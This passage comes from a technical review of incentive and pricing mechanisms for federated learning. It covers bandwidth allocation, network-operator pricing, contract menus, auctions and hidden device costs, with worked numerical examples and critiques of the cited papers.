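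Doubling the bandwidth doesn't halve the upload time, because a wider channel also picks up more noise. *Energy Efficient Federated Learning with Hyperdimensional Computing over Wireless Communication Networks* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the signal-to-noise ratio by the bandwidth. Extra bandwidth helps less when the signal is weaker. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise on 1 MHz, a second MHz makes the upload 54% faster, but if it is only a tenth as strong, the second MHz makes the upload 2% faster.

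A wider channel can still save energy, because the device can send the same data in the same time at lower power. For the device with the strong signal, doubling the bandwidth cuts the energy needed to upload in the same time by 60%.

Some devices cannot upload within their energy limits. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Acceleration in Wireless Federated Learning*, prove that an upload needs a minimum amount of energy however slowly the device transmits. For the device at 100 metres, the minimum is about 0.42 joules, and transmitting at the full 0.1 watts takes 0.44 joules. The device therefore cannot take part if the owner allows less than the minimum per round. In their formula, more bandwidth lowers the minimum, but only because they keep the noise constant as bandwidth grows.

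Wang and colleagues call their method a Stackelberg game, although it has no prices. The leader chooses devices that reduce the model's loss, giving priority to those that have gone many rounds without contributing. The follower assigns channels, processor speeds and transmission power so that the round ends as soon as possible. A server that controls its devices can use this method, but the method doesn't give device owners a reason to take part.

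### The price of finishing on time

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the server pays a device for each second it finishes before a cutoff. Suppose the server wants the device to finish in T seconds. Uploading takes part of that time, leaving t = T − upload time for training.

Training takes a fixed number of processor cycles, W, so the processor has to run at W/t cycles per second. The energy this uses is κW³/t², where κ depends on the chip. Shortening the training a little costs extra energy at a rate of 2κW³/t³ per second saved. The device speeds up until this extra cost equals the payment for a second, so the server has to offer

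price per second = 2βκW³ / (T − upload time)³

where β is the owner's cost per unit of energy.

Suppose the server wants the device to finish training and uploading in 1 second. The device has 0.8 seconds to train if uploading takes 0.2 seconds, but only 0.4 if uploading takes 0.6. In the second case, its processor must run twice as fast and use four times the energy, and the price per second rises eightfold. As the upload time approaches 1 second, the price grows without limit.

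The total payment also depends on the cutoff. With the simulation's cutoff of 10 seconds, a device that finishes after 1 second is paid for 9 seconds. For the device with the 0.2-second upload, that is 22.5 times the cost of its training energy. With a cutoff of 1.5 seconds, the device would choose the same speed, because the price per second is the same, but the server would pay an eighteenth as much. The payment would still be 25% more than the cost of the training energy, and the difference would have to cover the upload energy. Zhang and colleagues treat the cutoff as given, so they don't consider this saving.

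They also give every device the same bandwidth. The formula shows how much a server could save by dividing it differently. Suppose two devices have the same training to do and one unit of bandwidth each, and their uploads take 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The server has to pay the second device eight times as much as the first to get both to finish in 1 second. If the server moves 0.4 units of bandwidth from the first device to the second, the uploads take 0.33 and 0.43 seconds. The first device's payment rises by 73%, the second's falls by 66%, and the total bill halves.

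### Finishing together

Zhang and colleagues prove that all hired devices should finish at the same moment. The slowest device sets the length of the round, so if another one finishes early, the server can cut its price until it finishes with the rest. The exception is a device that already receives the lowest price it will accept, since a lower price would make it leave.

Devices should also finish together when the server divides bandwidth without paying them. Xu, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Bandwidth Allocation for Multiple Federated Learning Services in Wireless Edge Networks*, look for the split that makes a round as short as possible. Suppose one phone trains for 2 seconds and another for 5, an upload takes 6 seconds on 1 MHz, and the two share 3 MHz. With an equal split, each upload takes 4 seconds and the round lasts 9 seconds. If the slower phone gets 2 MHz and the faster one 1 MHz,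 both finish after 8 seconds. Any other split would make the round longer, because one phone would have less bandwidth and finish later.

A server that can set both prices and bandwidth can help a slow phone by giving it a wider channel or by paying it to run its processor faster. Neither paper examines this choice.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm finds the best round length by starting with the lowest price each device will accept, then repeatedly raising the price for whichever device is slowest. It stops when a shorter round is no longer worth the extra payment. The server aims to minimize the sum of an estimate of the model's remaining error, the training time and the payments.

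Choosing which devices to hire is harder, because there are about 848 million ways to choose 10 devices out of 40. The heuristic starts with all 40 and calculates the total cost without each one in turn. It drops the device whose removal lowers the cost most, then repeats until dropping any device would raise the cost or only 10 remain. This takes at most 765 price calculations.

The heuristic can stop too early because it considers only one removal at a time. If two devices have very slow uploads, dropping only one loses data without making the round much shorter, but dropping both might be worthwhile.

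In the simulation, 40 devices with 100 to 2,000 CIFAR-10 photos each competed for 10 places. The model was nearly as accurate as when the server picked the 10 devices with the most data, and training took slightly longer than when it picked the 10 fastest. The server's total cost was lower than under either of those rules, random selection, or a single price for all devices.

The researchers acknowledge that a single buyer can leave owners with almost no profit, and they suggest competition between servers as a remedy. They also expect devices to earn more if the model accounts for differences in their data, since the server can't easily replace a device with unusual data.

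### Three units of bandwidth for A, B and C

In the running example, suppose the upload costs are 1/b for A, 2/b for B and 4/b for C, where b is the device's bandwidth, and the server has three units of bandwidth to divide among them. Other papers use the same form, including *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Social Network with Mobility* (2025), where the time and energy of an upload are both inversely proportional to bandwidth.

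When each device gets one unit of bandwidth, the upload costs are again 1, 2 and 4, and at v = 10 the server still earns 18.75 by hiring A and B at a price of 5.

A device's lowest acceptable price, 2√(ce), falls as its bandwidth b rises. It is now 2/√b for A, 4/√b for B and 8/√b for C. To hire all three at a price p, the server has to give them at least 4/p², 16/p² and 64/p² units of bandwidth. These add up to 84/p², which equals 3 when p = √28, or about 5.29.

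The server therefore gives A 1/7 of a unit, B 4/7 and C 16/7, and posts 5.29. It buys 4.63 units of training and earns 21.80. (Separate prices for the three devices would add less than 0.1.)

The server's gain comes out of A's and B's profits. A would have accepted a price of 2 with its original bandwidth, so the server can take away most of that bandwidth and A will still train. A's upload cost rises from 1 to 7, and its profit falls from 5.25 to zero. B and C also earn zero, so the price would need a small safety margin.

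Total surplus falls from 25.1 to 21.8, even though C now trains. The three devices spend a total of 12.25 on uploading, up from 3 for A and B under the equal split. The server has no reason to avoid this waste, because it doesn't bear the upload costs.

The total upload cost of all three devices is lowest when their bandwidth shares are proportional to the square roots of 1, 2 and 4. A then gets 0.68 units, B 0.96 and C 1.36. With this split, C's lowest acceptable price is 6.86, and the server does slightly better by paying all three devices that price than by hiring only A and B at 5.

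| Bandwidth for A, B, C | Server's best price | Who trains | Server's profit | Devices' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 | A and B | 18.75 | 6.38 | 25.13 |
| 0.14, 0.57, 2.29 | 5.29 | All three | 21.80 | 0 | 21.80 |
| 0.68, 0.96, 1.36 | 6.86 | All three | 18.84 | 14.10 | 32.95 |

The last split is also the one a planner would choose to maximize total surplus. At a price of 10, it would produce a surplus of 37.3, the most these three devices can achieve. The server prefers the second split because it earns 3 more that way, although total surplus is 11 lower.

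Who divides the bandwidth therefore matters as much as who sets the price. A server that does both can divide the bandwidth in a way that removes the devices' profits. An outside body that wanted training done efficiently would give A several times as much bandwidth as the server does. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) also aims for efficiency, using an auction that chooses the devices, their numbers of training steps and their bandwidth together to maximize total welfare.

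The result for C assumes that its upload cost falls as 4/b. C has a weak signal, so extra bandwidth may not lower that cost much. If the cost stayed near 4 whatever C's share of the bandwidth, the server would do better to hire only A and B.

The setting in *DaringFed* (2025) is close to this example. Devices arrive one at a time, and the server offers each one a reward and an amount of communication resources. More resources lower the device's cost, and the device joins only if the reward exceeds that cost. The server can therefore replace some of the reward with bandwidth, as in the example, where B accepts a price of 4 with one unit of bandwidth or a price of 2 with four units.

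### A network operator with its own price

On a mobile network, the bandwidth is usually controlled and sold by a phone company rather than the server, so the price of bandwidth becomes part of the cost of participating.

A single price per unit of bandwidth would lead devices to divide it in the efficient proportions. If uploading with b units of bandwidth costs a device k/b and each unit is priced at w, the device's total cost is lowest at b = √(k/w), which gives the square-root split. But each device then pays the operator an amount equal to its upload cost, on top of that cost. At a bandwidth price that shares three units among A, B and C, C would train only for 9.70 or more. The server wouldn't pay that much, so it would post a price of 5 again, and A and B would buy all the bandwidth at about 0.65 per unit.

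The operator can also charge more than is needed to share out the bandwidth. Suppose it charges a fee for each upload before the server sets its price, and the devices again have upload costs of 1, 2 and 4. The operator can earn at most about 11.6 from A and B together, but about twice that from A alone. With a fee just under 24, A trains only at a price of almost 10, which the server pays because it still makes a tiny profit. B and C stay out, and the operator takes nearly all of the surplus.

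Ding, Gao and Huang (2023), in *Joint Participation Incentive and Network Pricing Design for Federated Learning*, study this three-way relationship and cap the operator's price, on the grounds that regulators would. They divide each training round into time slots, such as the 24 hours of a day, and the operator sets a price for each slot. The server offers a menu of data amounts and rewards. Each user picks an item from the menu and a slot for the upload, or stays out. A user's payoff is

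reward − θd − p(t) − β(n + h)²

where d is the amount of data, θ the user's cost per unit of data and p(t) the price of slot t. The last term is the cost of congestion. It depends on the number n of training users who upload in that slot and on the other traffic h. The operator's own costs also rise with the square of the total traffic.

If users don't mind congestion, the operator does best to fill the quietest slots first, evening out their traffic, and to charge the same price in every slot that training users choose. Suppose three slots carry 1, 3 and 6 units of other traffic, and six users each have a one-unit update to send. Four use the first slot and two use the second, bringing both to 5 units, and nobody uses the third. The sum of the squared traffic is then 86, compared with 98 if two users went to each slot.

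If users do mind congestion, the quiet slots still attract more training users but end up with less total traffic than the busy ones. An extra user slows down everyone else uploading in the same slot, so the operator has to lower the price to compensate. The more training users a slot already has, the more expensive it is for the operator to add another.

Ding and colleagues compare two orders of moves. In the vertical structure, the operator sets its prices, then the server sets its rewards, and then the users choose. In the horizontal structure, the operator and the server announce at the same time. The vertical structure is better for all three sides because the server knows the network prices before it chooses its rewards. With simultaneous announcements, the server's reward may not cover the network charge, in which case users don't participate.

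The operator and the server could get stuck in the same way. If the operator charges 100 and the server offers no reward, neither gains by changing its own price alone. The server won't pay a reward large enough to cover the fee, and the operator can't earn anything from a device that gets no reward, whatever fee it sets.

Ding, Gao and Huang (2025), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning With Dynamic Network Pricing*, add a structure in which the operator and the server coordinate, and find that it outperforms the other two. They also propose setting prices for longer periods, because changing the price in every slot is complicated.

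In simulations, the schemes cut the server's cost by up to 24.87% and raised the operator's profit by up to 1,245.25% compared with earlier methods. The largest increase in profit, to about 13 times as high, is probably so large because the method used for comparison produced a small profit.

### Several training jobs on one network

Bandwidth also has a price when several servers need it at once. *Fair Allocation of Bandwidth At Edge Servers For Concurrent Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Hossen, Siddika and Zhang, 2024) describes a market with the roles reversed. The leaders are edge servers, which sit between the devices and the cloud and sell their upload bandwidth. The followers are the training jobs, each with a fixed budget for connecting as many of its devices as possible.

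Hossen and colleagues state, without a full proof, that all edge servers charge the same price in equilibrium. That price is the lowest at which no job can afford to connect another of its waiting devices. Each job gets bandwidth roughly in proportion to its funds, unless it runs out of devices to connect.

The edge servers and jobs can approximate this price without knowing everyone's funds. Each edge server sets its price to the total requests it has received divided by its bandwidth, and the jobs shift requests towards cheaper edge servers. This repeats until the lowest price is more than 90% of the highest.

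In tests with five jobs and five edge servers on MNIST digits, the researchers made some jobs' devices crowd around a few edge servers. They compared the market with edge servers that divide their bandwidth in proportion to the requests. These are the accuracies when each device had two of the ten digits:

| Crowding | Crowded job, proportional | Crowded job, market | Uncrowded job, proportional | Uncrowded job, market |
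|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 79.1% |
| Two jobs on three edge servers | 69.9% | 74.1% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Three jobs on one edge server | 32.2% | 48.9% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Four jobs on one edge server | 47.7% | 50.8% | 92.1% | 92.8% |

The row without crowding has the same two jobs in the first and third columns. The market does about 3 points worse there, which suggests that differences of a few points may be chance. The 17-point gain with three jobs on one edge server is much larger. With four jobs on that server, there isn't enough bandwidth for any price to help much.

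Xu and colleagues let one network operator sell bandwidth to all the jobs and measure each job's success by the number of rounds it completes. Each added unit of bandwidth helps a job less than the last, because bandwidth shortens the uploads but not the training. A round is worth one unit of money in their model, so each job buys bandwidth until another unit would cost more than the rounds it would add are worth. The operator sets the price at which total demand equals the available bandwidth. Xu and colleagues prove that this price maximizes the total number of rounds.

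Maximizing the total number of rounds can leave a few jobs with most of the bandwidth. The operator can therefore add a charge that grows with the number of rounds a job achieves, with its size determined by a setting between 0 and 1. At 0 the operator maximizes total rounds, and at 1 it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of each job's rounds, which favors jobs that have completed few rounds.

Job owners may also exaggerate how much bandwidth they need, so the operator can ask for bids instead. Xu and colleagues tested both approaches with five jobs of 10 to 18 devices sharing 10 MHz. When the owners cooperated, the jobs completed about 494 rounds in total in a 20-second period. With five bids for each job and the fairness setting at 0.5, they completed 492. The job with 10 devices completed about 7 fewer rounds under bidding than under cooperation, and the job with 18 completed about 5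 more.

The cooperative method already gives full weight to fairness, so a setting of 0.5 should have produced more rounds in total. With bidding, it produced slightly fewer in this case, probably because the operator had only five points on each job's demand curve.

Federated learning services can also compete without a seller. In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Communication and Computation Co-Optimization in Non-Cooperative Federated Learning Services* (2025), each service chooses its number of devices, its bandwidth, its processor speed and how coarsely to round its updates. The services learn their strategies by trial and error, each guessing what the others will do. This can reach a stable outcome when the problem is too complicated to solve with a formula, but it doesn't show what a unit of bandwidth is worth.

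### Devices that choose their edge server

Devices near several edge servers can choose which one to join, and each new arrival leaves less bandwidth for the others. *Design of Two-Level Incentive Mechanisms for Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines this choice with a Stackelberg game between a cloud server and the edge servers. The devices that join an edge server form a coalition and share its bandwidth equally. The cloud server pays each edge server for improving the model, and the edge server decides how many times to combine its devices' updates before passing on the result.

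Bandwidth limits how much the devices can train, because uploads take time away from training. If the cloud waits 20 seconds and the edge server combines updates seven times, a device has about 2.9 seconds for each cycle. If each upload takes 1 second, the device trains for 13 seconds in total. If the edge server combines updates only four times, the device trains for 16 seconds but has fewer chances to learn from the others.

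Chu and colleagues compare three rules for when a device may change coalitions. Under the selfish rule, it moves whenever it gains. Under the Pareto rule, it moves only if no device in either coalition is worse off. Under the third rule, it moves if the total utility of the two coalitions rises. After each move, the system redivides the bandwidth between the two coalitions.

In an example with 12 devices, four edge servers and 5 MHz of bandwidth, the coalition with the highest price for training received 1.70 MHz, more than the 1.25 MHz it would get from an equal split. Over 800 runs, the rule based on total utility gave the devices the highest average combined utility. On CIFAR-10, this rule raised accuracy by up to 3% compared with the alternatives.

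The winning rule may require a device to move even when moving makes it worse off, so a real scheme would have to compensate its owner. The devices also have no computing cost in this model, so they always train for as long as the time allows, and the price affects only which coalition they join. Oddly, the congestion cost rises with the coalition's total upload speed, so extra bandwidth can make the devices worse off even when no other device joins.

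### Devices that set the price

In *Joint Service Pricing and Cooperative Relay Communication for Federated Learning*, Feng, Niyato and colleagues (2018) reverse the usual order of moves. The devices lead by setting a price for each unit of their data, and the model's owner follows by deciding how much to buy from each. The value of s units from a device is a − b·exp(−cs), where b is the most that its data can add and c determines how quickly the gains run out. The owner buys until another unit is worth no more than the price q:

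s = (1/c) ln(cb/q)

In the paper's example, processing data costs the devices almost nothing. If relaying didn't affect the choice, a device would earn the most by charging cb/2.718, which sells 1/c units. The device then takes 37% of the value its data could add, and the model's owner keeps 26%. The remaining 37% is lost because the device charges too much and the owner buys too little. The owner also got too little training when the server led, but in that case the cause was that the server paid devices too little.

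The devices also save energy by passing on each other's updates. A relay averages the updates it receives with its own and sends the result as a single file the size of one update, so relaying uses little extra energy. In return, it collects a fee from each device it helps. An update has to arrive before the relay finishes its own training, so a device with more training to do makes a better relay. Devices that share a relay also interfere with each other's signals.

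In the paper's example of nine devices, six sent their updates directly to the owner. Device 3 sent its update through device 7, and devices 5 and 6 sent theirs through device 4. Device 4 charged the lowest price, sold the most data and had a slow processor, so it was still training when the updates from devices 5 and 6 arrived. A relay can therefore benefit from a low price in two ways, by selling more data and by having time to collect relay fees.

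Feng and colleagues attribute device 7's price, the highest of the nine devices, to the extra information in its combined update. Their value formula, however, counts only the data that a device trains on itself, so the owner pays nothing extra for an update that includes another device's work. Device 7 would have charged the most even without relaying, about 60 per unit, because it has the highest c times b.

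## Setting prices when devices' costs are hidden

The server needs to know a device's computing and upload costs to work backwards from the device's response. Often only the owner knows these costs, and can earn more by misstating them.

### What a lie is worth

At v = 10, a server that sets a separate price for each device pays C the lowest price C will accept, 2√(ce) = 8. If C reports an upload cost of 5 instead of its true cost of 4, the server calculates a lowest price of about 8.94. C then supplies 1.12 units and makes a profit of 1 instead of nothing, while the server's profit from C falls from 2 to about 1.18. The server will hire C at any price below 10, so C can report an upload cost just under 6.25 and make almost 2.25, leaving the server almost no profit from C.

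The server can't detect this lie from how much C trains, because the upload cost doesn't affect how much a device supplies once it takes part. Lies about computing cost are harder to hide. If C reported a computing cost of 5 instead of 4, the server would again pay 8.94 per unit but would expect only 0.89 units. C would have to train that little to avoid suspicion, and its profit would be 0.8.

Zeng and colleagues call a scheme incentive compatible when every participant does best by truthfully declaring its contributions and costs. This section covers only costs and treats faked training as a separate problem.

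### Posting prices and learning from the responses

A server that posts a price can infer some of the devices' costs from their responses, without asking for them. If A supplies 2 units at a price of 4, its computing cost must be 4/(2 × 2) = 1. But the server learns only that A's upload cost is at most 4, since A would otherwise have stayed out.

To find C's lowest price, the server can keep halving the range that contains it. The range starts between 5, which C refuses, and 10, which is all a unit is worth. The server offers 7.5, which C refuses, then 8.75 and 8.125, which C accepts, and then 7.81, which C refuses. After these four offers, C's lowest price must be between 7.81 and 8.125.

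An owner who understands this has a reason to refuse profitable offers. If C turns down 8.75, it gives up a profit of 0.79 in that round, but the next offer, 9.375, would earn it 1.49. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after workers who hold back because their employer would raise their targets if they produced more. It matters much less when the server offers thousands of phones the same price, because a single refusal barely changes what the server learns.

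Searching for the best single price can also go wrong when every device is honest. At v = 12, the server earns less at a price of 7 than at 6. If it raised the price one step at a time and stopped when its profit fell, it would settle on 6 and miss the best price, 8, where C joins.

*A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, by Zhan, Li and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to set the total payment that edge nodes share, without access to the nodes' costs. A neural network chooses the next payment based on the last five payments and the amount of data each node contributed in response. It learns from the server's resulting utility, which is the value of the data minus the payment.

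In one test, two nodes had unit costs of 1.5 and 4. The payment converged to 4.5, the same amount a fully informed server would choose. When the cheaper node's cost rose to 3.5, the learned payment fell to 2.5, again close to what that server would choose.

The researchers compared this with random payments and with repeating the best payment so far. Neither baseline used the nodes' costs, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but both are weak. Because the amount of data in this model is proportional to the payment, a server that knows how much it values data could find the best payment after one round. For example, if it paid 3 and received 0.545 units, each unit would have cost 5.5. With the paper's value curve, 10 × ln(1 + data), the best payment would then be 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. Learning is more useful when the server doesn't know its value curve, which is the situation Zhan and colleagues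 have in mind.

The nodes in the test also learned their best responses beforehand in a simulated game where each could see the others' past choices, although the paper assumes that nodes keep their choices private. Each node maximized its profit in the current game, so none held back data to raise later payments, and the test doesn't show how the scheme would handle this ratchet effect.

### Pricing against a range of possible costs

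A server may know how costs vary among devices without knowing the cost of any particular one. Suppose it knows that a device has the same computing cost as C, 4, but knows only that its upload cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 6. At a price p, the device takes part if its upload cost is at most p²/16. A higher price makes the device more likely to take part but leaves the server less profit on each unit.

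| Price | Chance that the device accepts | Server's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 38% | 0.89 |
| 8 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 8.25 | 56% | 1.02 |
| 9 | 77% | 0.86 |

The best price is about 8.25. If the server knew each device's upload cost exactly, it would earn 1.89 on average, so without that knowledge it loses nearly half its potential profit from such devices. The server also needs to assume the right range of upload costs. If they actually ran from 4 to 8, only 6% of devices would accept 8.25.

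### Hidden information on both sides

Devices can also lack information that the server has. In *DaringFed*, the scheme for devices that arrive one at a time, the server doesn't know an arriving device's computing power, and the device doesn't know how much bandwidth it will get.

The server chooses a reward and how much to reveal about the bandwidth. Economists call the second choice Bayesian persuasion. For example, suppose a device's training cost is 1 with good bandwidth and 4 with poor bandwidth, both are equally likely, and the reward is 2. A device that knows nothing about the bandwidth expects a cost of 2.5 and doesn't train. If the server always reveals the bandwidth, the device trains when it is good, which is half the time.

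The server can get more training by announcing "good" whenever the bandwidth is good and also half the time when it is poor. A device that hears "good" knows there is a two-in-three chance that the bandwidth is good. Its expected cost is exactly 2, so it takes part, and it now trains three-quarters of the time for the same reward. This works only if the device knows the announcement rule and the server is bound to it, as it must be to its price.

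In *DaringFed*, the server also has to learn how many devices will accept each reward. For each level of computing power, it records how often devices accepted offers that required at least that level, then adds a margin for uncertainty, √(ln N / (2n)), where n is the number of offers and N is the number of devices. With 1,000 devices, the margin is 0.59 after 10 offers and 0.19 after 100.

Learning algorithms usually add such a margin to encourage trying options with little data. Here it discourages trying untested rewards, because the server is minimizing its payments and the margin raises the estimated acceptance rate, which raises the expected payments.

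The model has other problems:

- The server minimizes its payments subject to a minimum standard of computing power, but nothing in the formula requires anyone to take part. The lowest reward allowed is therefore always the cheapest choice.
- The inequalities that define the equilibrium are the wrong way round, so they describe the highest cost instead of the lowest.
- A device compares the reward with its cost at the average bandwidth, when it should use its average cost. In the paper's synthetic test, a device that just accepted the reward would lose about 11% of it on average.

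The researchers also trained models on four image datasets, with one device arriving in each of 2,000 time slots. They compared the full scheme with versions that lacked one or both of its parts. The table gives the accuracy with neither part, and the percentage points that each part added on its own and together:

| Dataset | Accuracy with neither part | Gain from learned rewards | Gain from persuasion | Gain from both |
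|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 43.1% | 14.4 | 17.3 | 21.4 |
| MNIST | 83.4% | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.7% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 67.2% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 16.99% is the average relative improvement in accuracy over the version with neither part. Most of it comes from FEMNIST, where accuracy rose by half, while the average gain on the other three datasets is about 6%. The weaker versions used less information by design, so the test shows that the two parts help each other but not that the scheme beats a well-chosen fixed reward. Every device had the same public cost formula, so the server had only one unknown number to learn about each device.

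### A menu of contracts

The server can offer several contracts, each with a fixed amount of training for a fixed payment, and let each device choose one instead of estimating each device's costs. *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (2019) applied this idea to phones early on, and Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call contract theory the most common approach when a central server runs the training.

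Suppose the server knows that it faces one device with A's costs and one with B's, but can't tell which is which. If it could, it would offer A 26 for 5 units and B 14.5 for 2.5 units, and keep all the surplus. With hidden costs, A would take B's contract, because it can do B's work at a cost of 7.25 and keep the other 7.25 as profit. To get 5 units from A, the server must leave A at least that much profit, so it has to pay at least 26 + 7.25 = 33.25.

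The server can earn more by making B's contract smaller, because A then gains less by taking it. If B's contract is for x units, its payment must cover B's costs of 2x² + 2. A could do the same work at a cost of x² + 1 and keep the remaining x² + 1 as profit, so A's own contract must give it at least that much. The server's total profit is then 21 + 10x − 3x², which is highest at x = 5/3.

| Offer | A's contract | B's contract | Server's profit | A's profit | B's profit |
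|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 5 units for 26 | 2.5 units for 14.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Same work, costs hidden | 5 units for 33.25 | 2.5 units for 14.5 | 27.25 | 7.25 | 0 |
| Best menu | 5 units for 29.78 | 1.67 units for 7.56 | 29.33 | 3.78 | 0 |
| Single price of 5 | 2.5 units for 12.5 | 1.25 units for 6.25 | 18.75 | 5.25 | 1.13 |

A's profit of 3.78 is an *information rent*, the amount the server has to give up because it can't identify A. Information rents are also why the menu excludes C. A and B could both profit by taking a contract meant for C, so the server would have to pay them more to choose their own. Even the best contract for C would lower the server's profit by about 4.9.

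The server needs to know how common each type is. If devices like A are more than three times as common as devices like B, it should drop B's contract, because the extra rent it would pay the As would exceed the profit from the Bs. It also has to commit to the same menu in later rounds, because a device reveals its type by choosing a contract, and A would hide its type if it expected a worse offer next time.

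In *Paid with Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) require such a menu to meet the participation condition and to let each type earn at least as much from its own contract as from any other. By the revelation principle, a standard result in economics, the server needs only one contract per type. The scheme rewards participants with models of different accuracy. The server could easily give everyone a copy of the best model, but strong contributors would then choose the contract that asks for the least data.

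The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of types. In *Carpe Diem*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) design a menu that pays devices more for joining early, because poor data in the first rounds can permanently damage a model. With ten types, there are 10 participation conditions and 90 comparisons between contracts. They prove that only ten conditions need checking, namely that the least capable type breaks even and that each other type prefers its own contract to the one for the type just below.

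They also claim that every device earns exactly zero when the server knows its type, as in the first row of the table above. Their formulas don't support this. In their model, a higher salary lowers the device's utility and costs the server money, so the server would do best to pay no salary, which leaves the device with a profit. In trials, the scheme converged up to 300% faster than other incentive schemes. Much of this speedup may come from getting good data early, so the trials don't show how much the menu itself helps.

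Menus are harder to design when devices differ in two hidden ways. A device with c = 1 and e = 10 costs more than one with c = 4 and e = 1 for small jobs but less for jobs above 1.73 units, so the server can't rank them by cost for all job sizes. *Trade Privacy for Utility* (2023) describes Ding and colleagues' contract for devices that hide both their training costs and communication delays. It objects that contract schemes of this kind still rely on prior knowledge of the owners' private information.

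### Auctions

In an auction, devices state their own prices, and the payment rule can remove the reason to exaggerate. Suppose the server wants one unit of work from each of two devices, and three devices bid their true costs per unit: 2 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C. The server hires the two lowest bidders, A and B, and pays each of them C's bid of 8. A can't raise its payment by bidding more, because C's bid sets it. C can't gain by bidding less, because it would win only at a payment below its cost.

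The server pays 16 for units worth 20 to it, for a profit of 4. The payment is high because C's bid is high. With several more phones like B, the server would pay 4 each. The rule also fails if bidders cooperate. If the same person owned A and C, they could bid 9 for C and raise A's payment to 9.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is a more general rule that pays each device the value it adds for everyone else. If a unit of training is worth 10 to the server whichever device supplies it, the rule pays 10 per unit. Every device then reports its cost truthfully and does the amount of training that maximizes total surplus, but the server makes no profit. The server profits only if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. *JSAM* treats choosing devices and getting them to reveal their privacy costs as one problem, and sets payments to do both.

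Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, study participants who want the model to reach a given accuracy with as little effort as possible. They pay each participant exactly what its examples cost it, and prove that this gives participants no reason to lie. No other payment rule based on contributions has this property. The rule doesn't solve the problem of hidden costs, because the server has to know what an example costs.

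### Several servers and shared devices

Competition between servers can make information about devices' costs less important. Suppose a second server values a unit at 7, and each device sells to whichever server pays more. The server with v = 10 has to post slightly more than 7, since its rival would beat any lower price. It buys about 5.25 units from A and B and earns about 15.75, compared with 18.75 without the rival. The price now depends on the rival's value, so the server no longer needs to work it out from the devices' costs.

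A device can also train for several servers at once, and the servers then compete for its time. Wang and Yen propose an iterative double auction for this case, run by a neutral broker. The broker announces internal prices for data and processor speed. Each server bids for what it wants from each device, and each device bids to supply it. The broker calculates an allocation, raises the prices of resources in short supply and repeats until no bid changes by more than 1%. Servers and devices never reveal their full value and cost formulas.

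In simulations with four to twelve devices, the auction settled within eight rounds. Wang and Yen compared it with three other methods:

| Method | Information it used | Share of best possible welfare | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative double auction | Bids | 100% | 3.09 s |
| NSGA-II, an evolutionary search | Every server's values and device's costs | 100% | 0.26 s |
| PAM-N, an auction with a fixed number of rounds | Bids | 79.1% | 1.18 s |
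| PAM-S, a Stackelberg game led by the devices | Bids | 83.1% | 0.81 s |

The evolutionary search had information that a real broker wouldn't have, so matching it is a good result. The two weaker methods had roughly the same information as the double auction, so they are the fairer comparison. The simulation calculated allocations but didn't train any models.

The proof of truthfulness assumes that bidders are *price-takers*, who ignore their own effect on the price. This assumption is doubtful with four devices. Suppose a broker needs 3 units from A and B. With honest bids, the price is 4, and A supplies 2 units for a profit of 3. If A bids as if its computing cost were 2 instead of 1, the price rises to 6. A then supplies only 1.5 units, but its profit rises to 5.75.

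With 1,000 phones like A and 1,000 like B supplying 3,000 units, the same lie would move the price by about 0.001 and cut the phone's profit from 3 to 2. The auction is much less vulnerable to lying with many devices than with the few in the simulation. Profits in the simulation were also small. In one test, each device earned between 8 and 20 after costs of about 1,025, so a 1% higher reward would have raised its profit by at least half.

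### When a posted price is good enough

With squared costs and a fixed group of devices, the best single price is v/2, which the server can set without knowing the devices' costs. For A, B and C, v/2 is the best single price when v is 5, 10 or 16, and earns 96% of the maximum profit when v is 12. When v is 7, v/2 is slightly too low for B to take part, and the server loses nearly a third of the possible profit. With thousands of devices, each device's minimum price matters less, and the server can test a few prices on small random groups.

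Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, tested a posted price in a different setting, where a mobile operator pays customers not to withdraw their data from a trained model. The operator raises its price step by step, and customers sell as much as they like at each price. In 5,000 simulated runs, this achieved at least 99% of the welfare achieved by an operator that knew every customer's preferences and set each one a personal price. This is strong evidence that a simple price can be efficient even when the operator has far less information.

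A welfare result is weaker evidence about profit, because welfare doesn't depend on how the money is divided. In the running example, a price of 10 achieves all of the possible surplus but leaves the server with none of it. In Han and colleagues' model, the customers also bear no training or upload costs.

A menu can earn much more than a posted price, as the example with A and B showed, but it is more sensitive to errors in the server's cost estimates. If B's upload cost is really 2.1 instead of 2, B refuses its contract, and the server's profit falls from 29.33 to 20.22. If A's computing cost is also 1.2 instead of 1, A takes B's contract and the profit falls to 9.11, while the posted price of 5 would still earn 16.67.

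Posted prices can be in tokens instead of money. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), devices earn tokens for adding less privacy noise and spend them on the finished model. The server publishes both rates and doesn't need to know how much each owner values privacy, but the scheme works only for owners who want the model.

A server with thousands of phones and only a rough idea of their costs should start with one posted price. If it has reliable cost data for a few distinct types of device, it should consider a menu. If it needs a fixed amount of work and has many similar bidders, it should consider an auction. All of these methods work less well with a handful of devices, because each owner has more influence on the price.

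## Checking that the paid-for improvement is real

Paying for model improvement works only if the server can measure the improvement. The measurements are noisy, and device owners who are paid based on them have a reason to fake the results, so a server that knows every device's costs exactly can still pay for training that never happened.

### Four ways to measure a contribution

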